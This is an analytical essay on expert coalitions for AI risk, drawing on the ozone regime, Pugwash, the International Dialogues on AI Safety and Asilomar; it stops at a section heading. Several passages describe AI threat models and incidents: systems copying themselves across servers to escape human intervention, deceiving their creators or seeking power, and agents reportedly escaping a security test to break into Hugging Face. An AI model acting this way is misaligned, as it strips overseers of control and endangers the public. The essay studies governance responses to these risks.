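# Expert coalitions for reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI

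## What expert coalitions are and how they could reduce AI risk

An expert coalition is an organised group of specialists from several institutions or countries who work together to reduce a danger. Atmospheric scientists formed one in the 1970s and 1980s to protect the ozone layer, and others have formed to address nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They range from simple committees to organisations with laboratories and inspectors. In the 2020s, researchers, companies and governments began to build coalitions for artificial intelligence (AI), hoping to prevent a catastrophe, meaning loss of life or of human control on a very large scale.

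These groups worry most about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Models soon lose that status. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Training and running a model takes compute, which means both computing hardware and the operations that run on it. Frontier developers need so much compute that outsiders may be able to spot a large project by its data centres, even when they cannot see the model. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser.

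Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In May 2024, twenty-five researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wrote in the journal Science that this could happen if a system gained people's trust, acquired resources and copied itself across servers worldwide to escape human intervention. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the researchers' proposals to governments included fast-acting expert institutions to oversee AI.

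### Six functions

Expert coalitions can do six kinds of work, and older fields supply an example of each.

- Assessing evidence: about 150 scientists spent more than a year on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a three-volume study that the chief American ozone negotiator, Richard Benedick, in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), called the most ambitious analysis of the stratosphere ever.
- Setting norms, the shared expectations about what states or developers should not do: the International Civil Aviation Organization writes aviation standards, and states close their airspace to flights from countries without its certification.
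- Sharing information: American and Russian officials exchanged data on their nuclear forces under the New START treaty, one of the agreements that Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined for lessons about AI.
- Monitoring and testing: two scientific networks track ozone-destroying gases from remote stations around the world.
- Investigating accidents: air-crash investigators recover the flight recorders and publish the cause, so that other airlines can fix the same fault.
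- Verifying commitments: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into member states to look for evidence of banned production.

### The chain from finding to result

This work reduces a danger only if experts find something, people believe them, someone with power acts, and someone checks the result. The ozone scientists went through all four steps in a single episode involving a gas called CFC-11.

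CFC-11 is one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. CFCs destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments agreed to end CFC production worldwide by 2010. With production over, the amount of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen faster and faster, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly.

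Scientists used measurements from 13 remote sites and models of how long the gas survives in the atmosphere to calculate that emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in the years after 2013. Two stations in eastern Asia also detected polluted air, and researchers used wind data to trace part of the extra gas to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Scientists published the global rise in 2018. China inspected factories and announced tighter enforcement. By 2019 global emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes, according to *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) from NOAA, the American government agency that runs one of the two networks.

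It is uncertain how much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions the experts caused. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) concluded that enforcement in China and elsewhere was "probably" responsible. They ruled out the pandemic because emissions had returned to their old level before it began. But Chinese inspectors had found far less illegal production than the atmospheric figures implied. Eastern China accounted for 60 percent of the decline, give or take 30 percentage points, and nobody had located the rest because monitoring stations do not cover the whole globe. Still, the timing fits the scientists' account well, and it is hard to think of another reason for so many emissions to stop just after the announcement.

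A coalition can fail at any of the four steps. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty until defectors exposed it. Before that, governments had nothing to act on because nobody responsible for detecting violations had found any.

Experts may also find something and not believe it. In 1985 British scientists using balloon instruments in Antarctica reported that springtime ozone was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. According to Benedick, they had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. He also says that American and Japanese satellite data had prompted no alarm because programmers had set the computers to discard readings so far below what the models predicted.

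The difficulty at the third step is limited power to enforce the rules. After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with the OPCW's inspections, its penalty under the chemical weapons treaty was the suspension of certain rights and privileges. The nuclear inspectorate can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot impose a sanction.

Agreements also need verification. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but Wasil and colleagues observe that the lack of verification made it harder to confirm that they did. The ozone regime may be heading for a similar problem. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery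 advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### Epistemic communities and the ozone layer

Governments often cannot judge technical findings for themselves. The political scientist Peter Haas built a theory of expert influence on that fact in his *Introduction* (1992) to a volume of case studies. Its central idea is the epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for testing claims, and a policy project.

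In Haas's account, experts gain influence when leaders are uncertain. Leaders facing an unfamiliar problem may not know what is in their country's interest, and often they ask only after a crisis. The experts explain the problem's causes and likely consequences, and leaders use that explanation to decide what they want. Some members of the expert community take posts in ministries and international secretariats, so their views continue to reach policymakers after the initial alarm has passed.

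An expert coalition need not be an epistemic community, because experts who disagree about causes can still meet and write reports together. But Haas notes that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, the issue tends to be decided politically. This is a problem for AI because in 2023 Ho and colleagues found significant disagreement, even among experts, about the opportunities and dangers of advanced systems.

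Ozone is the standard example of the theory. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone theorised that chlorine in the stratosphere would destroy ozone for decades. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Many scientists and businesses attacked the idea. When treaty talks began in late 1986, thirty years of records still showed no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly.

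The European Community led the opposition to controls and relied largely on the data and arguments of a few chemical companies. Benedick recalls that his side came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol anyway, in September 1987, six months before an international panel reported hard evidence that ozone had thinned over the populated northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible. The treaty also required independent expert panels to review the science and the available technology periodically. As the evidence came in, governments extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

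Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than thirty-five interviews and on documents from the UN and the US State Department, credits the epistemic community with affecting the timing and strictness of the rules. Its members persuaded individuals and gained control of some decision-making channels. Their most important success, in his view, was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because other governments and firms then had to adjust. Benedick was a participant in these events as well as a witness to them. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members Haas identified, lists him alongside Molina and Rowland.

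Not everyone accepts that scientists brought about the Montreal Protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that the treaty was shaped by DuPont's economic interests, the political impact of the ozone hole, and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules offered DuPont a market for newer, more profitable chemicals. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, thinks that neither profit nor expert consensus explains the evidence by itself. This seems right. The scientists supplied a reason for controls, and DuPont had less reason to resist them once it had something else to sell. Anyone who uses ozone as a precedent for AI should ask whether the leading AI companies have a comparable substitute.

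The treaty's results are less disputed than its causes. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. If the policies in force at the time of the 2022 scientific assessment stayed in place, WMO expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports newer research suggesting that space debris and emissions from chemical feedstocks could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

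### Credible, relevant and legitimate at once

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that scientists who advise governments have traditionally focused too narrowly on being right and looking right, and that their advice should also be relevant and legitimate. Advice is credible if its audience thinks it is scientifically sound. It is relevant (the paper's term is "salient") if it bears on a choice the audience faces and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if the audience thinks the process behind it was fair and gave different interests a proper hearing. Because all three depend on the audience's judgement, the same report can pass with one government and fail with another.

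Their main claim is that advice has to meet a minimum on all three counts, with several audiences at once, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had plenty of science behind it, but it addressed questions that didn't much interest the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored it. The climate panel had a different problem in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that it had too few scientists from their countries.

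The test is hard to pass because improving one of the three qualities can weaken another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but critics can then say that politics has tainted the science. If officials are excluded, the experts may work on questions that officials don't need answered. Broader membership makes a process fairer but can also make it less focused. The fieldwork behind these claims covered water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, none of which involves secret technology or military rivalry, so for AI the framework is best used as a list of ways a coalition could fail.

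### Four designs for AI

Ho and colleagues asked what kinds of international organisation could do this work for advanced AI. They listed eight functions, grouped them into four idealised institutions, and acknowledged the weaknesses of each. Four of the eleven authors were at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models such institutions would study or oversee.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the technology's opportunities and risks. Its precedents are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the equivalent panel for biodiversity, and the panel that assesses ozone science under the Montreal Protocol. The commission's scientists would need protection from political pressure by the governments that appoint them. The paper questions whether they could count on it, since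 AI risk has no large, settled research field to resist such pressure. Wide representation would make the commission more legitimate but might make agreement harder to reach. The paper suggests that smaller, less formal advisory panels may suit the pace of the technology better.

The Advanced AI Governance Organisation would have more authority. It would set international safety standards, help states adopt them, and perhaps monitor compliance. The proposed precedents are civil aviation, the Financial Action Task Force (which sets rules against money laundering) and the nuclear inspectorate. Monitoring could range from self-reporting by states to inspections of large data centres, but more intrusive monitoring would be harder to agree on. One weakness is that international standard-setting is slow compared with frontier AI development. States would also need a reason to join. One option is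 to restrict imports of AI from countries that lack certification, as in aviation; another is to make access to advanced AI or compute conditional on membership. It would also be hard to decide which models to cover, because billions of people already use AI every day.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would focus more on access than on restraint. This partnership of governments and companies would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to societies that the market serves badly, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does with vaccines. It could also reward countries that accept safety rules. But the most useful systems are general-purpose, so distributing them may also spread the means of misuse. The paper also questions whether the Collaborative would do much for poorer countries, where people need education, infrastructure and local businesses before they can use the technology.

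Finally, an AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse, with large amounts of compute and access to companies' models. It would be modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the fusion project ITER. The project might draw safety researchers away from AI companies, where they are closest to the systems they study. Companies may also refuse to give outsiders access to a model that someone could copy, which would hinder some research more than others. Outsiders can develop tests of a model's abilities through an ordinary remote connection, but to study its internal workings they need the model itself, though perhaps not the newest one.

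Two of the six functions, sharing warnings and investigating accidents, are not listed separately among the paper's eight, though the paper does not present its list as exhaustive. Both tasks begin after something has gone wrong or nearly has, and most of the discussion in 2023 was about future dangers.

### Five questions for comparing coalitions

The useful questions for judging what a coalition can do are who appoints its experts, who pays for them, what they can see, what they can compel others to do, and how fast they work. Its name and stated purpose reveal little about its abilities.

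Governments know that the way experts are appointed affects their legitimacy. In 1987 Benedick recommended that a formal international body assess climate change, in place of a small and largely self-selected group of scientists. Some officials who had opposed environmental measures supported him because they expected governments to gain more control over the science. Funding limits what even well-chosen experts can attempt. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. It also matters whether the money comes from the companies being examined.

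Expert bodies differ in what they can observe. Ozone scientists could measure banned gases without anyone's permission because the gases drift across borders. An AI model on a company's servers gives off no such trace, so outside experts depend heavily on the access the developer grants. Powers of compulsion also vary widely. Many expert bodies can only publish, whereas the OPCW can send inspectors into any member state. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in Science in 2024, calls for governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

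About five years after the decline in CFC-11 levels first slowed, scientists announced that emissions had risen. That was soon enough to limit the damage to the ozone layer, but an AI coalition that took five years would be reporting on a model its developer had replaced long before.

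## Pugwash and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Diplomats use "track II" for security talks between people who do not speak for their governments, and "track I" for official talks. A track II coalition has no inspectors and cannot give orders, so it works only if its members persuade people who can. The best-known example is Pugwash, a series of conferences that has brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. Its closest counterpart in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023.

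### How unofficial talks work

When a diplomat suggests a compromise, it counts as an offer. The other side may treat it as a concession and ask for more, and opponents at home may call it weakness. A scientist at a private meeting can suggest the same compromise at little risk. If colleagues from the other side find a flaw, the idea goes no further and no government has lost anything. If they like it, they can all explain it to officials at home, who are free to adopt it, change it or present it as their own.

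In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (2001) described the customs of the organisation he helped to found. Participants represent only themselves, and the organisers keep journalists out, especially from small meetings on immediate political problems. Rotblat believed this let participants talk more freely than delegates to official negotiations usually can.

The method requires people who are independent enough to discuss ideas their government has not approved, yet close enough to power that officials will listen to them afterwards, and few people are both. The method also leaves little evidence, because the talks are private and politicians who take up a scientist's suggestion have little reason to say where it came from.

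### From a manifesto to a conference

Rotblat had already seen one scientists' group fail for lack of independence. The British Atomic Scientists Association, founded in 1946, had vice-presidents with close ties to the establishment. Once Britain decided to build its own bomb, the vice-presidents in effect vetoed any antinuclear statement, and the group lost what influence it had.

Pugwash began with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. After his BBC broadcast in December 1954 on the dangers of the hydrogen bomb, he decided to ask eminent scientists from around the world to join him in warning governments, and he wrote to Albert Einstein, who signed shortly before he died. Russell wanted signatories from both the left and the right, but only one of the eleven, Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from a communist country. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955,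 called on scientists to hold a conference on how to avert the danger.

Within days Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio industrialist, offered to pay for the meeting anonymously if the scientists held it in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. The organisers did not take this very seriously at first. They had planned to meet in New Delhi, where Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had offered hospitality, but Russell cancelled after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. They then asked Eaton whether his offer still stood.

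Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash in July 1957. About 70 percent were physicists, and several had worked on the American atomic bomb. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants broadly agreed on the hazards of nuclear energy, international control of it, and scientists' responsibilities. He credited their scientific training and their trust in one another's research. That explanation is flattering to the participants, who included Rotblat himself. They may also have agreed because people willing to travel across the world to discuss a manifesto probably support much of it already.

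A committee of five, three of them from Britain, took charge of later conferences. Rotblat and the American editor Eugene Rabinowitch asked scientists in their two countries what kind of meeting they wanted. Very few chose large gatherings that would issue resolutions to the world. Most preferred either smaller meetings where scientists could clarify their own thinking or still smaller ones aimed at influencing governments. Pugwash held both kinds, and eventually ran up to ten small workshops a year.

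### Did Pugwash influence treaties?

Nathan Gardels writes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Pugwash was influential in achieving the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, but he offers no evidence. The Nobel Peace Prize that Pugwash and Rotblat shared in 1995 does not establish that influence either.

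The missile-defence treaty is a good case because the idea behind it was not obvious. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that shields against missiles would feed the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's shield. Many Soviet officials thought that defending their own cities was plainly good. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made a similar argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, but Kosygin rejected it. The two countries signed the treaty in May 1972, limiting each to two defended sites.

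Soviet scientists had therefore heard the argument eight years before their government signed, and some of them were in a position to pass it on. But other developments in those eight years could also explain the treaty. The United States began building defences of its own, which gave Moscow something to bargain over. In 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of stopping the American programme. Both countries also had reason to doubt that expensive interceptors would work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains the treaty by the instability that the arms race had created and gives unofficial talks no role.

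Pugwash probably made the case against missile defence familiar in Moscow earlier than it would otherwise have been. A stronger claim would need a Soviet document that traces a change of position to the Pugwash conversations. Soviet leaders took up another Pugwash idea faster, but it achieved less. Scientists discussed sealed automatic seismic stations in September 1962, and Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three of them that December, but the treaty signed the following year left underground tests legal.

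Moscow was campaigning for nuclear disarmament while hurrying to build up its own arsenal, and some Western critics saw Pugwash as a tool of that campaign. Soviet scientists could not travel freely, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences used its influence to decide who took part. Rotblat replied that the academy sent its best people, including some who were not afraid to disagree with official policy.

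Rotblat also told a story about Alexander Topchiev, a Communist Party member who led the Soviet group. In 1960 Topchiev formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the request as obvious propaganda, and the committee turned it down. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it. Rotblat was recalling this some forty years later, but the story shows how a delegate could obey instructions and still hope they would fail.

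How much the critics' objection matters depends on the purpose of the talks. If Soviet delegates repeated their government's line, their agreement is weak evidence of what independent scientists believed. But a private channel between governments needs people whom those governments trust. A Soviet dissident might have spoken more honestly in Nova Scotia but had no access to Soviet leaders afterward.

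### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first Dialogue in October 2023, shortly before the first intergovernmental AI safety summit. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran the event with a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

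The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, began as a project inside FAR.AI and had become an independent non-profit by May 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). Private donors fund this work, as Eaton did for Pugwash. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* lists two grants totalling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the Dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Open Philanthropy made its grants under a programme on risks from advanced AI, so the participants are unlikely to lose its funding by voicing concern about those risks.

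The dates, places and recommendations of the first four meetings come from the IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Those of the fifth come from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) and its longer Chinese announcement.

| Meeting | Date | Place | Main recommendation |
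|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park | Coordinate safety research and governance worldwide |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Set red lines that AI developers must not cross |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Treat AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Require proof of safety and make red lines verifiable |
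| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Work together to prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the signatories warned in the first statement that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, that future systems might escape human control, and that even well-behaved systems could destabilise existing institutions. In Beijing they were more specific, and wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

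At the Shanghai meeting, they cited examples as evidence that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and tended to do so. They asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring before and after release, and to support an international body that would coordinate standards and verification.

In London the signatories addressed the threat from criminals and terrorists. They expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and considered some damage likely because preparation had lagged. The full text, which appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), recommends testing models before release once they reach an agreed level of hacking ability, with rules "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Developers would give trusted defenders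 early access so that they could fix weaknesses before wider release.

The signatories thought biological misuse would soon follow. They asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and proposed filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall.

This change of emphasis may have been good diplomacy, because the United States and China can both fear a terrorist with a capable model without admitting that their own companies are the problem. The statement singled out the two countries as having a particular responsibility to coordinate.

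The Dialogues publish more than early Pugwash did. Their signed public statements are much like the large public meetings that few of the scientists Rotblat consulted wanted. Participants also held private meetings, with senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai after their technical discussions, and with policymakers in Venice, where they presented their statement directly. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but this account comes from the organisers, and the officials may just have been polite.

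### What the scientists agreed in Venice

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice statement, is the fullest plan the Dialogues have produced. It calls on governments to treat AI safety as a benefit to every country and to separate work on it from their wider competition over AI. Its proposals are grouped under three headings.

To prepare for emergencies, each government would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. An international body would then bring these authorities together to agree on minimum measures, including model registration, incident reporting, and tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance). The authorities would also write a joint plan for severe incidents. In time, the body might set standards for verification, and countries could deny market access to those that ignored them.

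Under the safety assurance proposals, governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing one of the Beijing red lines. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would need enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims, and governments could require outside experts to approve the case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut down a model operating outside the conditions in which its developer had shown it to be safe.

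Verification research is meant to make all this credible to rivals. The signatories wanted methods that would let a government check a developer's test results without exposing the developer's secrets, and that might later let governments check one another's declarations of large training runs. The tools would include audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Governments, companies and philanthropists would support the work through global funds. The version Gardels printed in *Noema*, a magazine whose parent institute hosted the meeting, sets the eventual target at a third of spending on AI research and development, while the version in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents has "a significant fraction" instead.

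The signatories would require developers to prove with high confidence that a very advanced model is safe, but they concede that the science needed to control such models does not yet exist and that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model. Taken strictly, the requirement would halt development above the thresholds until that science existed. That may be the right policy, but it is much more demanding than the phrase "safety assurance" suggests, and a government could welcome the statement without realizing this.

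### Have governments listened?

Western governments have adopted some measures that resemble the Dialogues' proposals, but the timing often means the Dialogues can't simply be credited with them. For example, several governments had set up AI safety institutes before the Venice meeting, and the signatories praised them for it.

The record on binding rules is poor. In September 2026, five months after the London statement asked for more than voluntary commitments, six American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement mechanism. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international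 body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The Venice signatories, who also included Bengio and Hinton, had asked for an international body and incident reporting two years earlier, which suggests that governments had not acted on the request. A few days before the letter appeared, the European Union's technology chief said that the EU's existing AI law was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

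Governments also have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before one of the 2026 meetings. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. The American official who spoke at the meeting emphasised adoption and economic growth.

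Chinese leaders have used language closer to that of the Dialogues. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American AI safety institute. WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) says that AI should always remain under human control. The Dialogues' Shanghai statement had called on governments and researchers to ensure this a year earlier. The similarity may not reflect the Dialogues' influence, since the wording is generic and MIRI dates China's willingness to engage on global AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the first Dialogue.

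### The Qiushi essay

The strongest sign that the concern has reached official Chinese writing is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in November 2026 under the byline Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid increase in AI's abilities, they might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

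Western participants in the Dialogues could have written those sentences, but that does not show that the Dialogues caused them. The essay's list of international efforts on AI includes the United Nations, the G20, the BRICS countries and other intergovernmental groups, and a new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, but the essay does not mention the Dialogues. It cites Xi's speech that July as its guide.

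An attack by AI agents could also have alarmed the party's writers, without any influence from visiting professors. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month *Qiushi*'s website carried a commentary by Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"), which began with the break-in and treated it as something people had long feared. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from researchers at the American developer Anthropic had also drawn attention in China.

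One possible link to the Dialogues is that Zhong Yan quotes Hinton, who told a Shanghai conference in 2025 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI escaping control completely. Hinton also took part in the Dialogue held in Shanghai that July. His presence there may have helped spread the argument, but he is famous enough to be quoted in China anyway.

The essay's remedies are also quite different from those agreed in Venice. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a just and reasonable global AI governance system"), an extract that *Qiushi* reissued later in November, recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. The essay criticizes export controls and small clubs of countries that bypass the United Nations. As jacquesthibs notes, it does not call for slowing down, and some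 readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

Better evidence of influence would be a distinctive policy, such as a Chinese rule requiring safety cases above an early-warning threshold, drafted by officials who had met the scientists. Even then, the influence would be hard to trace because the same people sit on several bodies. Bengio chairs an international scientific report on AI safety. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements, was a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, runs Singapore's AI safety institute. Haas expected experts to gain influence this way, by taking posts close to policymakers, but it means nobody can tell at which meeting they persuaded them.

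### A new Pugwash

Many people have drawn a parallel with nuclear weapons. The Beijing signatories recalled that scientists and governments had worked together to avert catastrophe during the Cold War. Gardels presents the Dialogues as a similarly urgent exchange between rivals. In July 2026, an assembly of Nobel laureates in Rome discussed nuclear weapons and AI together, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

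Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role alongside diplomats in arms control for military AI. They doubt the time is right for agreed limits, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. As an alternative, they discuss confidence-building measures, in which rivals reduce risk through openness and cooperation before accepting any restrictions. Unofficial talks are well suited to such measures because participants can find out what each side would be willing to reveal before a government has to commit.

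The comparison is weakest when it comes to employers. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are leading the development of AI, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. A physicist could persuade an official in Washington or Moscow whose government owned the weapons, but an official persuaded by an AI scientist must still restrain several competing companies.

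Gardels hopes that "disinterested scientists" can counterbalance the ambitions of big technology companies. Most signatories of the Dialogues' statements work at universities or research institutes, but not all are disinterested. The Beijing signatories include the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both of which are Chinese developers. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and another Shanghai signatory advised Elon Musk's xAI.

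These commercial ties may be an advantage, for the same reason that it helped Pugwash to have Soviet academicians who could get a hearing in the Kremlin. But the Western participants have few such ties. The website's lists for the first four meetings identify nobody as an employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta. Executives from those companies could tell the other participants what restraint they would accept if their competitors accepted it too, and take the response back to people with the power to delay a model.

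## The Asilomar conference and the call for AI red lines

Scientists at the Pugwash and IDAIS meetings had to persuade the officials and executives who controlled the technology. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists had a simpler task because they were worried about their own experiments. They stopped and asked colleagues around the world to do the same. Within two years the US government had rules for the whole field. Since 2023 AI researchers have repeatedly tried to set norms by publishing limits and collecting signatures, with much less success.

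### The 1974 letter

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg could not rule this out, so he postponed the experiment.

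In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed an easy way to splice genes into bacteria, so many more laboratories could soon do this work. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy gave the task to Berg. He and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published their answer in *Science* in July 1974.

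"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules," a letter published in 1974, asked researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. It urged caution, but not a pause, in inserting other animal DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to consider guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. The letter acknowledged that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

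### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice at an open bench to a sealed laboratory with filtered air. Biological precautions involved using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The biological option made agreement easier because scientists who could not afford a sealed laboratory could use weaker bacteria instead.

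Some participants did not want rules. Watson had changed his mind and thought the halt should simply end, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that guidelines would become law. On the last evening, lawyers told the participants that they could be sued if an organism they had made injured someone. According to many accounts, that session won over the doubters.

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. A researcher who wanted to clone random pieces of primate DNA, for instance, needed a laboratory at the highest physical level, or one level lower if the bacterium they used had passed stricter tests. The guidelines banned a few experiments, including any deliberate release of the new organisms into the environment.

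The risk estimates were mostly educated guesses. Scientists assumed, for example, that DNA from animals closely related to humans was more dangerous because it might carry viruses that infect people. But a graded system is easy to correct, and the NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated.

### Why the halt held

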